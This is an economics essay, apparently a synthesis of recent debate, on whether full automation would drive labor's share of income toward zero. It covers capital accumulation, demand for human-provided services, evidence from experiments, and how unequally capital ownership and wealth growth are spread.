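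Krier also says people would stop contributing useful work alongside AI only if AI were so superior that a person just got in the way, computing power were very abundant, bottlenecks disappeared, and demand for anything human were zero. The last condition is stricter than Trammell and Patel's argument requires, because labor's share can fall toward zero while people still buy human work, as long as spending on it grows more slowly than the economy.

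### Working out when accumulation stops

In the earlier example, where capital's weight is 0.4 and the elasticity is 2, the return on capital never falls below 16 percent. By Albrecht's condition, accumulation never stops if depreciation is 5 percent and investors require another 4 percent for waiting, because the hurdle is then 9 percent. If depreciation is 30 percent instead, the hurdle rises to 34 percent and accumulation stops almost as soon as it starts.

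| Hurdle rate | Capital per worker when accumulation stops | Capital's share at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 34 percent | 1.8 times its starting level | 47 percent |
| 20 percent | 36 times its starting level | 80 percent |
| 17 percent | 576 times its starting level | 94 percent |
| 9 percent | No limit | Rises toward 100 percent |

Albrecht is therefore right that Scenario B is possible even if the elasticity is above one. With capital's weight at 0.4 and an elasticity of 1.25, the value Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated, the return would eventually fall to about 1 percent, which is below almost any hurdle. The elasticity would have to be above about 1.6 for the return to stay above a hurdle of 9 percent, and above about 6.6 for a hurdle of 34 percent.

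But technology can also raise the return. If machines became three times as productive, the lowest possible return in the example would rise from 16 to 48 percent, exceeding even the higher hurdle. Automation would probably raise capital's weight too, as machines took over more tasks. At a weight of 0.8, the lowest return would be 64 percent without any other improvement.

These figures are only illustrative, because the example starts with capital worth one year of output. Three years would be more realistic, and would make every return a third as high. The lowest return would then be about 5 percent, below even the 9 percent hurdle, until productivity tripled and brought it back to 16 percent. The outcome depends on how quickly automated machinery could reproduce itself.

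*The AI Industrial Explosion* addresses this more directly. It uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it concentrated on the industries most important for making more machines. With no other technological progress, such an economy could double in about a year, even after allowing for construction delays and resource depletion. A return near 100 percent would easily clear Albrecht's hurdle. However, this is a maximum rate of physical growth, and it depends on today's input-output relationships still holding in a very different economy. Investors' returns would also depend on whether anyone will pay for what the extra machines produce.

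"Knife-edge" is the wrong term for Albrecht's condition. In growth theory it usually describes a result that holds only at one exact value, as in Trammell and Korinek's exception, where an elasticity of exactly one keeps labor's share constant. Scenario C requires the return to exceed the hurdle, which a wide range of values would satisfy. The condition is demanding because the return must exceed the hurdle forever.

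Labor's share could become tiny even if capital eventually stops growing. Albrecht writes that capital might stop growing only at levels "we can barely imagine", yet he puts capital's share at that point at perhaps 70 or 80 percent. Those two descriptions are inconsistent. In the example, if capital per worker grew a millionfold and then stopped, labor's share would be about 0.15 percent.

His example of land shows the same difficulty. If land always receives 5 percent of income and technology stands still, the return on other capital falls as it accumulates, but halves only after that capital grows about a millionfold. A high return could therefore stay above the hurdle long enough for labor's share to almost disappear. Land also counts as capital in Trammell and Patel's sense, so its 5 percent would not go to workers.

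Scenario B would be unequal enough to worry many people. In the earlier ten-person economy with a single owner of capital, a capital share of 70 percent gives a Gini coefficient for income of 0.63, which matches South Africa's record. Trammell and Patel's stronger claim, that almost everything will go to the richest and most patient savers, holds only if capital's share rises much further.

### Obsolescence and physical wear

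Albrecht adds obsolescence to physical wear because an investor loses money either way. Someone who buys a $100,000 robot and expects it to be worth $70,000 next year must charge enough rent to cover the $30,000 loss. This correctly describes what investors require.

But of the two kinds of loss, only breakdowns reduce the number of working machines. Suppose 5 percent of robots break down each year, and better manufacturing makes new robots of the same quality 25 percent cheaper each year. Investors see depreciation of about 30 percent, yet 95 percent of the robots still work, and each dollar saved next year buys a third more robots.

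If the 30 percent were all physical wear, people would have to reinvest 62.5 percent of output just to maintain the capital stock, even if capital produced output worth 48 percent of its value each year. If only 5 of those 30 percentage points were wear, they would have to reinvest about 10 percent.

Falling prices also raise the return on each dollar invested. Suppose the return starts at 16 percent, well below the hurdle of 34 percent, and robots get 25 percent cheaper each year. After one year, a dollar buys a third more robots and the return is about 21 percent. The return is 28 percent after two years and 38 percent after three, which is above the hurdle. If progress then stopped, so would obsolescence, and the hurdle would fall back to 9 percent.

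Obsolescence of this kind can delay investment, because buyers may prefer to wait for a cheaper robot. But it cannot permanently hold down the amount of useful machinery, because falling prices raise both the return buyers require and the return they earn on each dollar invested.

Albrecht's argument is stronger if machine prices fall instead because people run out of uses for what the machines produce. A dollar then buys more machines, but each is worth less to its owner. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell told Patel that a pessimistic way to state Moore's law, which usually describes steady progress in computing, is that "every 18 months, the value of computation halves." If the value of the machines' output fell as quickly as the machines' price, cheaper machines would not raise the return at all.

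But Patel pointed out in the same interview that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, even though newer chips are much better. He said this is because smarter models can do more valuable work with the same chip. If so, progress in software has more than made up for obsolescence in hardware. Three years of high rents show that older machines need not depreciate by 30 percent when AI progresses rapidly, but that rate could still return, since a temporary shortage of chips could also have kept rents high.

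### Whether labor could become worthless

Albrecht also argues that labor's share could reach zero without endless capital accumulation. If capital and labor were perfect substitutes, firms would switch entirely to robots as soon as robots were even 1 percent cheaper than people, and labor would become worthless however much capital existed.

Perfect substitution alone doesn't drive labor's share toward zero. In the formula Y = A × K + B × L, one more worker adds B to output, however many robots there are. Trammell makes this point in an earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, and concludes that wages in such an economy equal B. If a robot can do someone's job 1 percent more cheaply, the person can keep the job by accepting 1 percent less pay. Labor's share approaches zero only if the output of machines becomes vastly larger than B × L, either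 because there are many more machines or because each produces more.

Yale economist Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result by dividing work into "bottleneck" tasks, which are essential for growth, and "supplementary" tasks, which are not. As computing power expands, the economy automates every bottleneck task but may leave some supplementary work to people. Workers' wages then approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labor's share of income goes to zero. Wages could still be high if reproducing a person's work took a lot of valuable computing power.

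Wages could also fall toward zero, for a different reason. Trammell imagines an economy where some capital works alone and the rest is equipment that people use. Investors divide their money so that both kinds earn the same return. If the machines that work alone improve much faster than the equipment, investors move capital out of the equipment, leaving workers with less of it. When the equipment's weight in production is 0.4, making the machines that work alone eight times as productive cuts wages to a quarter of their former level, unless the technology that helps workers improves too.

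That effect could make labor nearly worthless even though people and machines are not perfect substitutes. Trammell doesn't think this is the most likely outcome. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a later essay for the research organization Forethought, he writes that wages rise in the most straightforward models, because robots would not outdo people by the same proportion at everything, so people and robots would both gain from trade. He gives the example of Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. He also thinks wages could fall to zero.

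### Mowshowitz's reply and a way to measure progress

Mowshowitz thinks most of this analysis misses the point. He asks why anyone would discuss how easily capital substitutes for labor "in a world in which capital has fully replaced labor". He is especially incredulous at Albrecht's remark, in the discussion that followed, that depreciation would keep capital finite and capital's share of income below 100%.

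Mowshowitz is right that past elasticities are a poor guide here. But machines that can do every job still wear out, and someone or something must pay to replace them. Trammell and Patel assume abundant capital in their definition of full automation, and Albrecht asks how capital would become abundant. The machines' ability to do every job doesn't explain that. A very high rate of self-reproduction would, but Mowshowitz doesn't estimate that rate.

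To see whether such self-reproduction is getting closer, Trammell has proposed tracing the money spent on a product back through its whole supply chain. A factory run entirely by robots might sell an appliance for $100, spend $50 on parts and $20 on replacing worn-out robots, and leave its owners $30. The factory itself pays no wages, but if half of the $70 it spends on parts and robots eventually goes to its suppliers' workers, labor receives $35 of the $100 and capital's share is 65 percent. Capital's share reaches 100 percent only when nobody is needed anywhere in the chain, including in making the machines.

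*Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project that Trammell works on, follows this measure and about eleven other indicators of rapid growth driven by automation. In July 2026, capital's share along the supply chain for American electronics, which Trammell had put at about 50 percent, was flat or falling slightly. The highest capital share in any sector was also flat, and below its peak from earlier in the century. Capital's share of the whole economy had continued to rise, which the lab counted as strong evidence of a transformation, but it found no decisive evidence overall.

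Narrower figures for electronics show no sign of rapid automation either. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Electronic Products* series, capital's share fell from 34 percent in 2021 to about 30 percent in 2024. The series divides payments to capital by the total value of production, including purchased materials, so its level can't be compared with the 50 percent capital share along the supply chain.

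Capital's share of the whole economy can rise because companies charge higher prices or because statisticians count more spending as investment, neither of which helps robots build robots. A supply chain that needed no people would be much stronger evidence for Trammell and Patel's argument. Even then, capital's share of all income could stop short of 100 percent if people spent more and more on human-intrinsic goods, which they value partly because a person provides them.

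However, a flat supply-chain share may not mean that full automation is far away. Jones and Tonetti model an economy whose tasks are "weak links", so that output depends heavily on the tasks that improve most slowly. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but very slowly, because the remaining human tasks limit output. Suppose machines take over nine of the ten steps in making a product and cut the cost of each from $10 to $1, while the last step still costs $10 in wages. Wages for that step then make up more than half of the total cost, up from a tenth. Labor's share along a supply chain could therefore stay high until machines take over the last few steps, and then fall quickly.

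## Whether demand for human work would keep labor's share high

Even if robots could build and run everything, people might still want a person to do some things, such as perform live concerts. If people spent most of their income on these human-intrinsic goods, labor's share would stay high no matter how many robots there were. The close-substitutes condition in the definition of full automation would then not be met.

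The dispute is about labor's share, which can fall even while wages rise.

### The case that people will want people

Ben Thompson argues in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, that "humans want humans". He thinks people listen to his podcast because he is human, and that his "uhms" and factual slips are part of the appeal. He is confident that most people will prefer sex with other people to sex with robots, however good the robots get. Courtship and competition for status would then continue, and nobody would impress a partner with perfect goods that any robot could make. He also expects plentiful AI art to make human art more valuable.

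Thompson also argues from history. Farming employed 81 percent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 percent two centuries later, as workers moved into jobs that nobody had imagined, such as podcasting. This is the weaker half of his case, because former farm workers found jobs that machines could not do, whereas under full automation machines could do the new jobs too. New kinds of work would keep labor's share high only if buyers insisted that a person do them.

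Podcasting is also an awkward example, because one host can serve millions of listeners. Trammell points out that a few top entertainers could keep labor's share above zero while everyone else's pay shrank as a fraction of the economy. That would do little to reduce the inequality he and Patel worry about.

Imas makes a broader case that does not depend on stars. In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), he describes a "relational sector" where the worker is part of what the customer buys. It includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and hotel staff as well as artists. He allows that labor's share may fall, but he claims that spending and jobs will move toward this sector as AI makes other things cheap, so labor will keep a substantial share of the economy.

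The same mechanism moved workers off farms. Suppose a household spends $50 on manufactured goods and $50 on services that people provide, and automation then cuts the price of the goods by 90 percent. Even if the household buys twice as many goods, it spends only $10 on them and has $90 left for services. Economists call the rising relative cost of services whose productivity doesn't grow "Baumol's cost disease", and Imas considers it good news here because it keeps money going to workers. But he puts more weight on rising income. He cites an estimate that over three quarters of past shifts between sectors happened because people wanted different things as they got richer, and about a quarter because relative prices changed.

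Imas finds the same tendency in how Americans spend today. In 2022 the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He counts nearly 50 million American jobs in relational categories. Those jobs are weak evidence that people prefer human workers, though. Until now no machine could have replaced most nurses or teachers, so hospitals would have had to hire people even if patients did not care who treated them.

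His opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, then reversed course and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said customers stayed longer because of baristas' handwritten notes, better seating and ceramic cups, the last two of which are capital.

### What buyers do when they know who made something

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the preference for human work with art prints. Participants bid real money, under rules that encouraged them to bid what a print was worth to them. The researchers varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had made the print, and whether it was unique or one of many copies. Imas told Patel in June that people valued a unique human-made print much more than a unique AI print. With 500 copies, he said, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the AI print's price showed "no difference".

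The essay's figures are less stark. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made prints and 21 percent to the value of AI prints. Imas suggests the gap exists because people see anything an AI makes as endlessly reproducible, even when told there is only one copy.

The experiment is evidence that people value human work, but much of the effect comes from rarity. In earlier experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that a random group of others could not have it. Bidders were anonymous, so they were not showing off. If people mainly want what others can't have, scarce goods that require little human work, such as private beaches, would satisfy them as well as handmade suits.

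Other studies that only ask people for their opinions also find a preference for human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower when told that a machine had made it, sometimes even when they said they could not tell the difference. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human.

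People may behave differently when they have to pay. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market with 1,025 participants for simple computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. Another AI produced rival games without human help, by sending the same agent a single message. Buyers said how much they would pay to play each game instead of a plain version, and those answers determined what they were charged and what the designers earned.

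In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Across the studies that compared informed and uninformed buyers, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. The 0.8-cent difference is well within chance. Correct guesses by the uninformed buyers do not explain the similarity, because they put the chance of a human designer at about 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for the human-designed ones.

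This result counts against Thompson's expectation that provenance will protect people who make digital entertainment. It matters less for Imas, because a one-minute game by a stranger offers neither rarity nor human contact, and even the "human" games used AI for coding. An image marketplace had similar results on a larger scale. According to Stanford's business school, categories with AI images had 88 percent more active sellers per month than those without, and the number of artists not using AI fell by a further 23 percent. The artists who left were probably the weaker ones, so a premium for the best human work could have survived.

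### How a mild taste could carry labor's share to one

Trammell himself has given the sharpest version of the argument for a high labor share, in the essay that Forethought published on 27 March 2026. He imagines people who consume only machine-made goods, K, and human work, L, and whose satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

As K grows, e^(−K) shrinks toward zero, so machine-made goods can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction. Human work can provide at most 1 unit. People with these preferences could live well without any human services and would never want them desperately.

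The value of one more unit is 10 × e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Prices must be proportional to these values, since otherwise people could do better by buying less of one and more of the other. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives

labor's share = L × e^(−L) ÷ [L × e^(−L) + 10 × K × e^(−K)]

There is only so much human work per person, so L can stay at 1 while machines multiply.

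| Machine-made goods per person | Machine-made goods that one unit of work buys | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 percent |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12 percent |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52 percent |
| 10 | 810 | 99 percent |

Eventually, each doubling of the supply of machine-made goods cuts their price by more than half, so the machines' owners earn less as supply grows, like the owners of the desert wells. Nearly all spending then goes to singers, athletes and others whose work cannot be multiplied. According to Forethought's essay, any ceiling on the satisfaction from machine-made goods eventually has this effect. If satisfaction rose with the logarithm of K, each doubling would halve the price exactly, and capital's and labor's shares would stay constant.

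These preferences also make human work a luxury. In Trammell's example, the economy supplies 5 units of machine-made goods and 1 unit of human work per person, and nearly everyone has a budget of 1. The price of machine-made goods divided by the price of work must equal 10 × e^(−5) / e^(−1), or about 0.18, and the average budget must exactly buy the average supply. The price is therefore about 0.10 for machine-made goods and 0.52 for work.

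Suppose one person's budget differs from everyone else's. If he is poor, he buys only machine-made goods, because the first units give him far more satisfaction for the money than human work would. Once he has 4 units, which cost him 0.38, he adds equal amounts of goods and human work. Since work costs over five times as much, about 85 percent of every further dollar goes to people. He spends 52 percent of his budget on human work if that budget is average, and 81 percent if it is ten times the average.

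### What standard models leave out

Most models of automation rule this outcome out with the simplifying assumptions that the economy produces a single good, "output", and that people can either consume it or turn it into new machines. The price of a machine relative to consumer goods is therefore fixed, so machines can't become cheap relative to concert tickets. In such a model, labor's share stays high only if labor remains a bottleneck in making machines as well as consumer goods. Demand for human work is unlikely to keep it a bottleneck in making machines, because few people care whether a human helped build a robot.

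Trammell argues that robots can build more robots without human help, so their number can grow very fast even while people's taste for human work limits consumption. In an example he gave Patel, one robot turns into 100 in a year. The return is enormous when measured in robots, but the number of ballerinas has not changed. If the price of a robot, measured in ballet tickets, falls to a hundredth of what it was, someone who gives up one ticket to invest can buy only one ticket a year later, a return of zero.

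The other assumption is that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are, which economists call homothetic preferences. Models often need this assumption to add different goods into one total, but it rules out luxuries, so growth can never shift spending toward human services. Models that make this assumption therefore cannot be evidence against Imas or Thompson.

### Why Trammell expects the share to fall anyway

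After making this case, Trammell concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labor's share but not reverse it. One reason is that machines cannot multiply certain other things either, including natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, raw materials and anything under patent. As machine-made goods become cheap, people could shift their spending to any of these. According to Forethought's essay, mining alone currently makes up 1.2 percent of US GDP (the value of everything the economy produces), while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent.

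Some machine-made goods could also hold their value because people use them to compete. An army needs more drones when its enemy has more, and advertising and computer security work the same way. If only a buyer's share of the total supply matters, doubling everyone's supply halves the price and leaves total spending unchanged. Military spending could take a growing share of the economy if the larger force almost always wins, because a slight lead is then very valuable. Spending on lawyers might shrink if extra argument stops affecting verdicts.

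Some people may also never tire of certain machine-made goods. Trammell suggests extra years of life, or changes to the brain that allow more wellbeing in the same time. His clearest example is a philanthropist who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, can use machines to create happy artificial minds, and values the millionth mind as much as the first.

Even a weak preference of this kind changes the outcome of his model. Suppose everyone can always get 0.01 units of satisfaction from one more unit of machine-made goods, a thousandth of what the first unit gives. With L still at 1, labor's share falls from about half when there are 37 units of machine-made goods per person to 1 percent when there are 3,700.

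### The time that human services take

People also have limited time. A film can be free and still not be worth watching, because it takes up an evening. Trammell expects machine-made entertainment to become so good that people will not want to spend the evening on anything else. He changes his formula accordingly:

u = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human services, and N is the quality of machine-made goods. If N × (1 − e^(−K)) is above 1, every hour spent with a human performer is a loss. When N is 2, a single unit of machine-made goods (K = 1) is enough to pass that threshold, since an hour with it is worth 1.26. People would then turn down human services even at a price of zero, so wages for that work could fall to zero, along with labor's share. Trammell compares this to riders who prefer a driverless Waymo taxi and would not take an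 Uber even if it were free.

A reader of his essay objected that people value many services because a human provides them, so a robot version would be a different thing, not a worse substitute. That is true of some services, but it does not answer the argument about time. A different thing can still take up the time people would have spent on the human service, as when someone stays home to watch a film instead of going to a play.

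The argument works better for entertainment than for care. A nanny saves parents time, and a patient who needs to discuss a diagnosis may prefer a doctor to a machine if both take twenty minutes. Trammell also notes that an audience can enjoy years of a musician's practice in one evening, so a short performance can contain a lot of labor.

### New goods

Trammell's most important reason is that machines will make new kinds of goods as well as more of the existing ones. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, where people produce horses, cheese and yurts, and few sing for a living. The economists might predict that people will one day have all the horses and cheese they want, while a song will take as much labor as ever, so singers will receive nearly all income. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of it, because people invented new goods such as cars and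 smartphones, and beyond some point would rather have their first smartphone than twice as many horses.

To include invention, Trammell lets the ceiling on satisfaction from machine-made goods rise:

u = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

N is the ceiling, which rises when new kinds of goods are invented. If K and N are both 10 and L is 1, labor's share is 9 percent. If K then rises to 100 but no new kinds of goods are invented, N stays at 10 and labor's share rises to 99 percent. If N also rises to 100, labor's share falls to 1 percent. In this second case, the worker is better off despite the smaller share, because a unit of work still buys as many machine-made goods as before, from a much wider range.

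This works only if invention is fast. Just to keep labor's share at 9 percent, N has to reach about 30 when K is 100, about 180 when K is 1,000, and about 1,270 when K is 10,000. The ceiling must therefore rise almost as fast as the number of machines, and it is not obvious that it would. Trammell replies that if good ideas become harder to find, people will devote a growing part of the economy to research. Machines could do that research, so the income would still go to capital. American spending on research and development has already risen from less than 1 percent of GDP before 1950 to 3.5 percent.

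Trammell finds the same pattern in soft drinks. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent as rivals invented hundreds of other drinks. It fell even though the company could limit supply to keep its price up, which workers as a whole cannot do. If 7Up had been the only rival and its makers had kept producing more of it, people would have tired of 7Up and spent a growing share of their soda money on Coke. The comparison assumes that consumers value human work the way they value a popular brand. Trammell grants that they may value it differently, since people pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better.

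The best statistical evidence, from Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), supports part of each side's case. Richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services, so growth by itself should raise labor's share. But labor's share did not rise after about 1980, because machines were also replacing labor. The paper's first version (Hubmer 2018) attributes the timing to the price of equipment. Until the early 1980s, that price fell by about 3 percent a year relative to consumer goods, and the two effects roughly canceled out. It then fell by about 6 percent a year, and labor's share declined.

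Hubmer concludes that capital and labor are gross substitutes, which conflicts with most estimates of the elasticity. Trammell interprets the same data differently. He thinks that if nobody found new uses for capital, its share of income would fall as it accumulated, and that part of capital's rising share is a reward to owners for inventing those uses. If machines took over the inventing, capital could become a gross substitute for labor even if it is not one today. On either interpretation, a growing taste for labor-intensive goods has not been enough to protect labor's share.

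By August 2026, Trammell put the chance at around one in three that something in fixed supply would permanently hold back GDP before growth had risen more than tenfold (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*). He lists six candidates, including "the human touch", natural resources and aspects of government, so he must put the chance that human work alone would do this below one in three.

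### The exchange between Imas and Trammell

At the end of his April essay, Imas wrote that Trammell asks what happens to labor's share in the very long run, whereas he himself asks where spending and jobs go once AI makes ordinary goods cheap. He also suggested looking at billionaires, who already own every machine-made thing they want and still pay for handmade clothes and hand-prepared food.

Trammell replied in the comments on Imas's essay that if this was the difference, his own analysis was the relevant one, because AI will create new goods as well as making old ones cheaper. He thought the example of the billionaires was weak evidence. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost nothing on them. The spending of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average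 income would be a poor predictor of how an American spends $40,000 today.

Imas answered that the focus on performers was misleading, since most relational work is in fields like care and teaching. He also thought today's rich were a better guide than medieval lords, who had no mass-produced alternatives. He argued that when machines take over a nurse's paperwork, the nurse is left with the work that patients most want a person to do. He conceded that he had overstated the difference between the two questions. Trammell allowed that if medicine and coffee count as partly relational, spending on such things may have risen a great deal over time. But he still did not accept today's billionaires as a guide, because the rich of any period can choose only among things that already exist.

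Trammell's argument about billionaires is stronger than Imas's. Imas is right that singers are too narrow a measure, but a wider category has the same problem as his 50 million jobs. Spending on nurses and teachers grew while only people could do the work, so it isn't evidence of how much patients and parents would pay for a human once a machine could do the work equally well.

By June the two had moved closer together. Imas told Patel that if new machine-made goods appear fast enough, and nothing similar happens in human services, labor's share "goes to zero" however much people like relational goods. He also said his own view holds only if replacing the human worker makes the service itself worth less, in enough jobs to matter. That was not true of horses, which engines could replace completely because people paying for transport did not care whether a horse provided it.

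Having far more robots than humans would not guarantee the robots' owners a large share of income. Patel at first found it absurd that people would spend less on trillions of robots than on a few billion humans. He withdrew the idea, saying that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, while work by the economist Chad Jones shows that computing's share of spending has fallen.

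### The data that would settle it

Imas complained to Patel that economists have almost none of the data they need, and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it. He would use conjoint analysis, which surveys people on their choices between packages, to learn what they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each part of it. Patients might choose between a fully automated visit and one in which a doctor delivers the diagnosis and machines do everything else. The difference in price would measure how relational that part of the doctor's job is.

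Participants in these tests should spend real money, because the games experiment suggests that stated preferences for human work may disappear when people have to pay for it. The tests should also cover nursing and teaching, where Imas expects most of the jobs to be. Researchers should repeat the tests as machines improve and customers get used to them.

As Patel pointed out, such tests cannot measure demand for goods that do not exist yet, such as a drug invented by AI that keeps improving people's health. Spending over time would be more informative. If incomes rose quickly and families spent a growing share on services provided by people, even though machines could already provide them equally well, Imas would be right, at least for that stage. Trammell would be right if families instead kept moving their money to new machine-made goods.

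### Owners who never tire of accumulating

Even perfect data on ordinary consumers might not settle the matter, because demand depends on who has money to spend, and a few people may have most of it. Readers of Imas's essay asked how a small number of capital owners could hire everyone else. One family can use only so many tutors and musicians, and each takes up some of the family's time.

Owners may also prefer to invest their wealth rather than spend it on consumption. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers, but keeps most of his fortune in Meta, which builds data centers. Elon Musk talks about launching cargo from the Moon, and Patel doubts he cares whether humans or AIs do the engineering. In the past such investment employed people, because people had to construct the buildings and run the machines. Once robots can do that work, an owner who keeps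 reinvesting pays no wages.

Trammell explained to Patel how differences in what rich people want could decide whether labor's share stays high. Suppose two equally rich people both enjoy human services, but one eventually has all the machine-made goods she wants, while the other always wants more, perhaps to explore the universe. The second has more reason to save, so in the long run he owns most of the wealth. Capital's share of the economy then approaches the share of his spending that goes to capital, which is close to 100 percent. By buying up machines, he also keeps their price from collapsing as they multiply.

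Competition for status could have the same result. Some people expect the rich to compete by hiring human servants and artists, because these are scarce, but the rich can also compete by owning things, such as a rocket company or the largest fortune. Those who compete by investing will end up richer than those who compete by spending. In the essay for Forethought, Trammell writes that two such investors could in principle be enough to drive capital's share to one.

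Imas doubted that many people want capital for its own sake. He said most want comfort first and then admiration, and that the great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries. He also argued that if people tire of machine-made goods, returns on capital will fall and the rich will have less reason to keep investing. Lower returns would discourage someone who saves to consume later, but not someone who wants the capital for itself. Patel and Trammell pressed him on whether a few exceptions would be enough, and he said he had "nothing to say about that."

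Trammell thinks such people have always existed. He said they have not taken over the economy so far because they died, and their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

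## Why some fortunes would outgrow the rest

A fortune can outgrow others even if its owner has no special love of capital. The owner only has to save a little more than other people, or earn a slightly higher return, for a long time. If full automation stops capital accumulation from raising wages and lowering returns, nothing in the market will offset these small advantages, and they will compound on wealth that is already very unequally distributed.

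### Who owns capital now

Wealth in the United States is much less equal than income, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75 against 0.42. (Trammell and Patel withdrew an earlier wealth figure of 0.83 in January.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone else held the same mix of assets, such as shares in one fund that owned all the world's capital, incomes would become proportional to wealth as capital's share of income approached one, and the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

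In practice, the rich hold far more of their wealth in companies, which stand to gain most from automation. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the public stock that American households owned in 2023:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all stock | Average holding, compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54 percent | 54 times |
| Next 9 percent | 39 percent | 4.3 times |
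| Next 40 percent | 6 percent | 0.15 times |
| Poorest 50 percent | 1 percent | 0.02 times |

The average household in the top group therefore owns about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock.

If holdings were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient for stock would be 0.9. Trammell and Patel think the real figure is probably well above that, but they warn that 0.9 is not a strict lower bound. In fact it is, because evening out a group's holdings means moving stock from people with more to people with less, which can never raise the coefficient. Ownership is narrower still for startups, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain even more than listed companies.

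Trammell and Patel expect companies to pay out more as automation advances, though their share prices might fall. Suppose a share pays $5 a year forever and the interest rate is 5 percent, so the share is worth $100. If automation raises the payment to $8 and the interest rate to 10 percent, the share's value falls to $80, but its owner's income rises by 60 percent.

### Why a modest house is poor protection

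Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly a home or part of one. Trammell and Patel call a cheap house "almost uniquely ill-suited" to benefit from automation. It does not help anyone make robots, computers or energy, and the very rich will not compete to buy it the way they might for a beautiful beach.

Even if robot factories and solar panels need more land, homeowners might not gain much, because land as such accounts for little of a typical home's price. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture at about $920 an acre. The rest of the home's value comes from the building, which slowly wears out, and from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy.

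They may be underestimating the value of being near other people. If Imas is right that people will keep paying for human company, land in lively cities could remain expensive. A house also saves its owner from paying rent, whatever happens to its price, but it gives the owner no share in the growth of companies.

Suppose one household has a $200,000 house and $10,000 in stocks, while another has $10 million in stocks. The second is about 48 times as rich. If stocks return 10 percent a year after inflation, both households reinvest everything, and the house keeps its value, the second household will be about 250 times as rich after twenty years. The first household also gets richer, but only from its stocks.

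### Four conditions for inequality to stop growing

Trammell and Patel say that income inequality would level off after full automation if everyone

- faced the same tax rate,
- suffered no shocks to their wealth,
- saved the same share of their income, and
- earned the same rate of return.

Every fortune would then grow at the same pace. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, which would be far higher than in any country on record, but at least stable.

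Progressive taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs could limit inequality. If taxes are the same for everyone and no such shocks occur, inequality can keep growing because people save different amounts or earn different returns.

When nearly all income comes from capital, a fortune's growth rate is the return multiplied by the share of income its owner reinvests. At a 10 percent return, someone who reinvests 90 percent of their income grows their fortune by 9 percent a year, while someone who reinvests half grows theirs by 5 percent.

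Suppose a group of heavy savers starts with 1 percent of all wealth and grows its wealth four percentage points a year faster than everyone else. If growth compounds continuously,

savers' wealth ÷ everyone else's wealth = (1 ÷ 99) × e^(0.04 × years)

| Years | Savers' share of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent |
| 50 | 7 percent |
| 100 | 36 percent |
| 115 | 50 percent |
| 150 | 80 percent |
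| 230 | 99 percent |

Higher returns would make this much faster, even if nobody's saving habits changed. At a 50 percent return, the same two saving rates produce a gap of 20 percentage points a year, and the savers own half of everything after 23 years. Rapid growth would therefore widen wealth differences between owners as well as shift income from workers to owners.

Piketty thinks the rich save more because they need to spend less of their income on necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, because saving keeps rising with income even among people who can easily afford necessities. Their argument holds whatever the reason, because people who persistently save more will eventually be among the richest, even if they were not at the start. A fortune that starts at a thousandth the size of another would catch up in about 173 years if it grew four percentage points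 a year faster.

The savers would have to keep this up for generations, though. If they started spending like everyone else after fifty years, their share would stop growing at 7 percent. They would therefore need heirs or trusts that follow the same plan, or they would need to live much longer than people do now.

Income would also overstate the savers' advantage in living standards for a long time. Suppose two people start equally rich and earn a 10 percent return on their wealth, but one reinvests 90 percent of that income and the other reinvests half. At first, the saver spends only a fifth as much as the other person, and the saver's spending takes about 40 years to catch up. Until then, the saver has more economic power but a less comfortable life.

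### Why large fortunes can earn more

Many investments have costs that do not depend on how much someone invests. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to research investments well enough to raise returns by two percentage points. The research would earn an extra $20 million a year for someone with $1 billion but $2,000 for someone with $100,000, so only the billionaire should pay for it.

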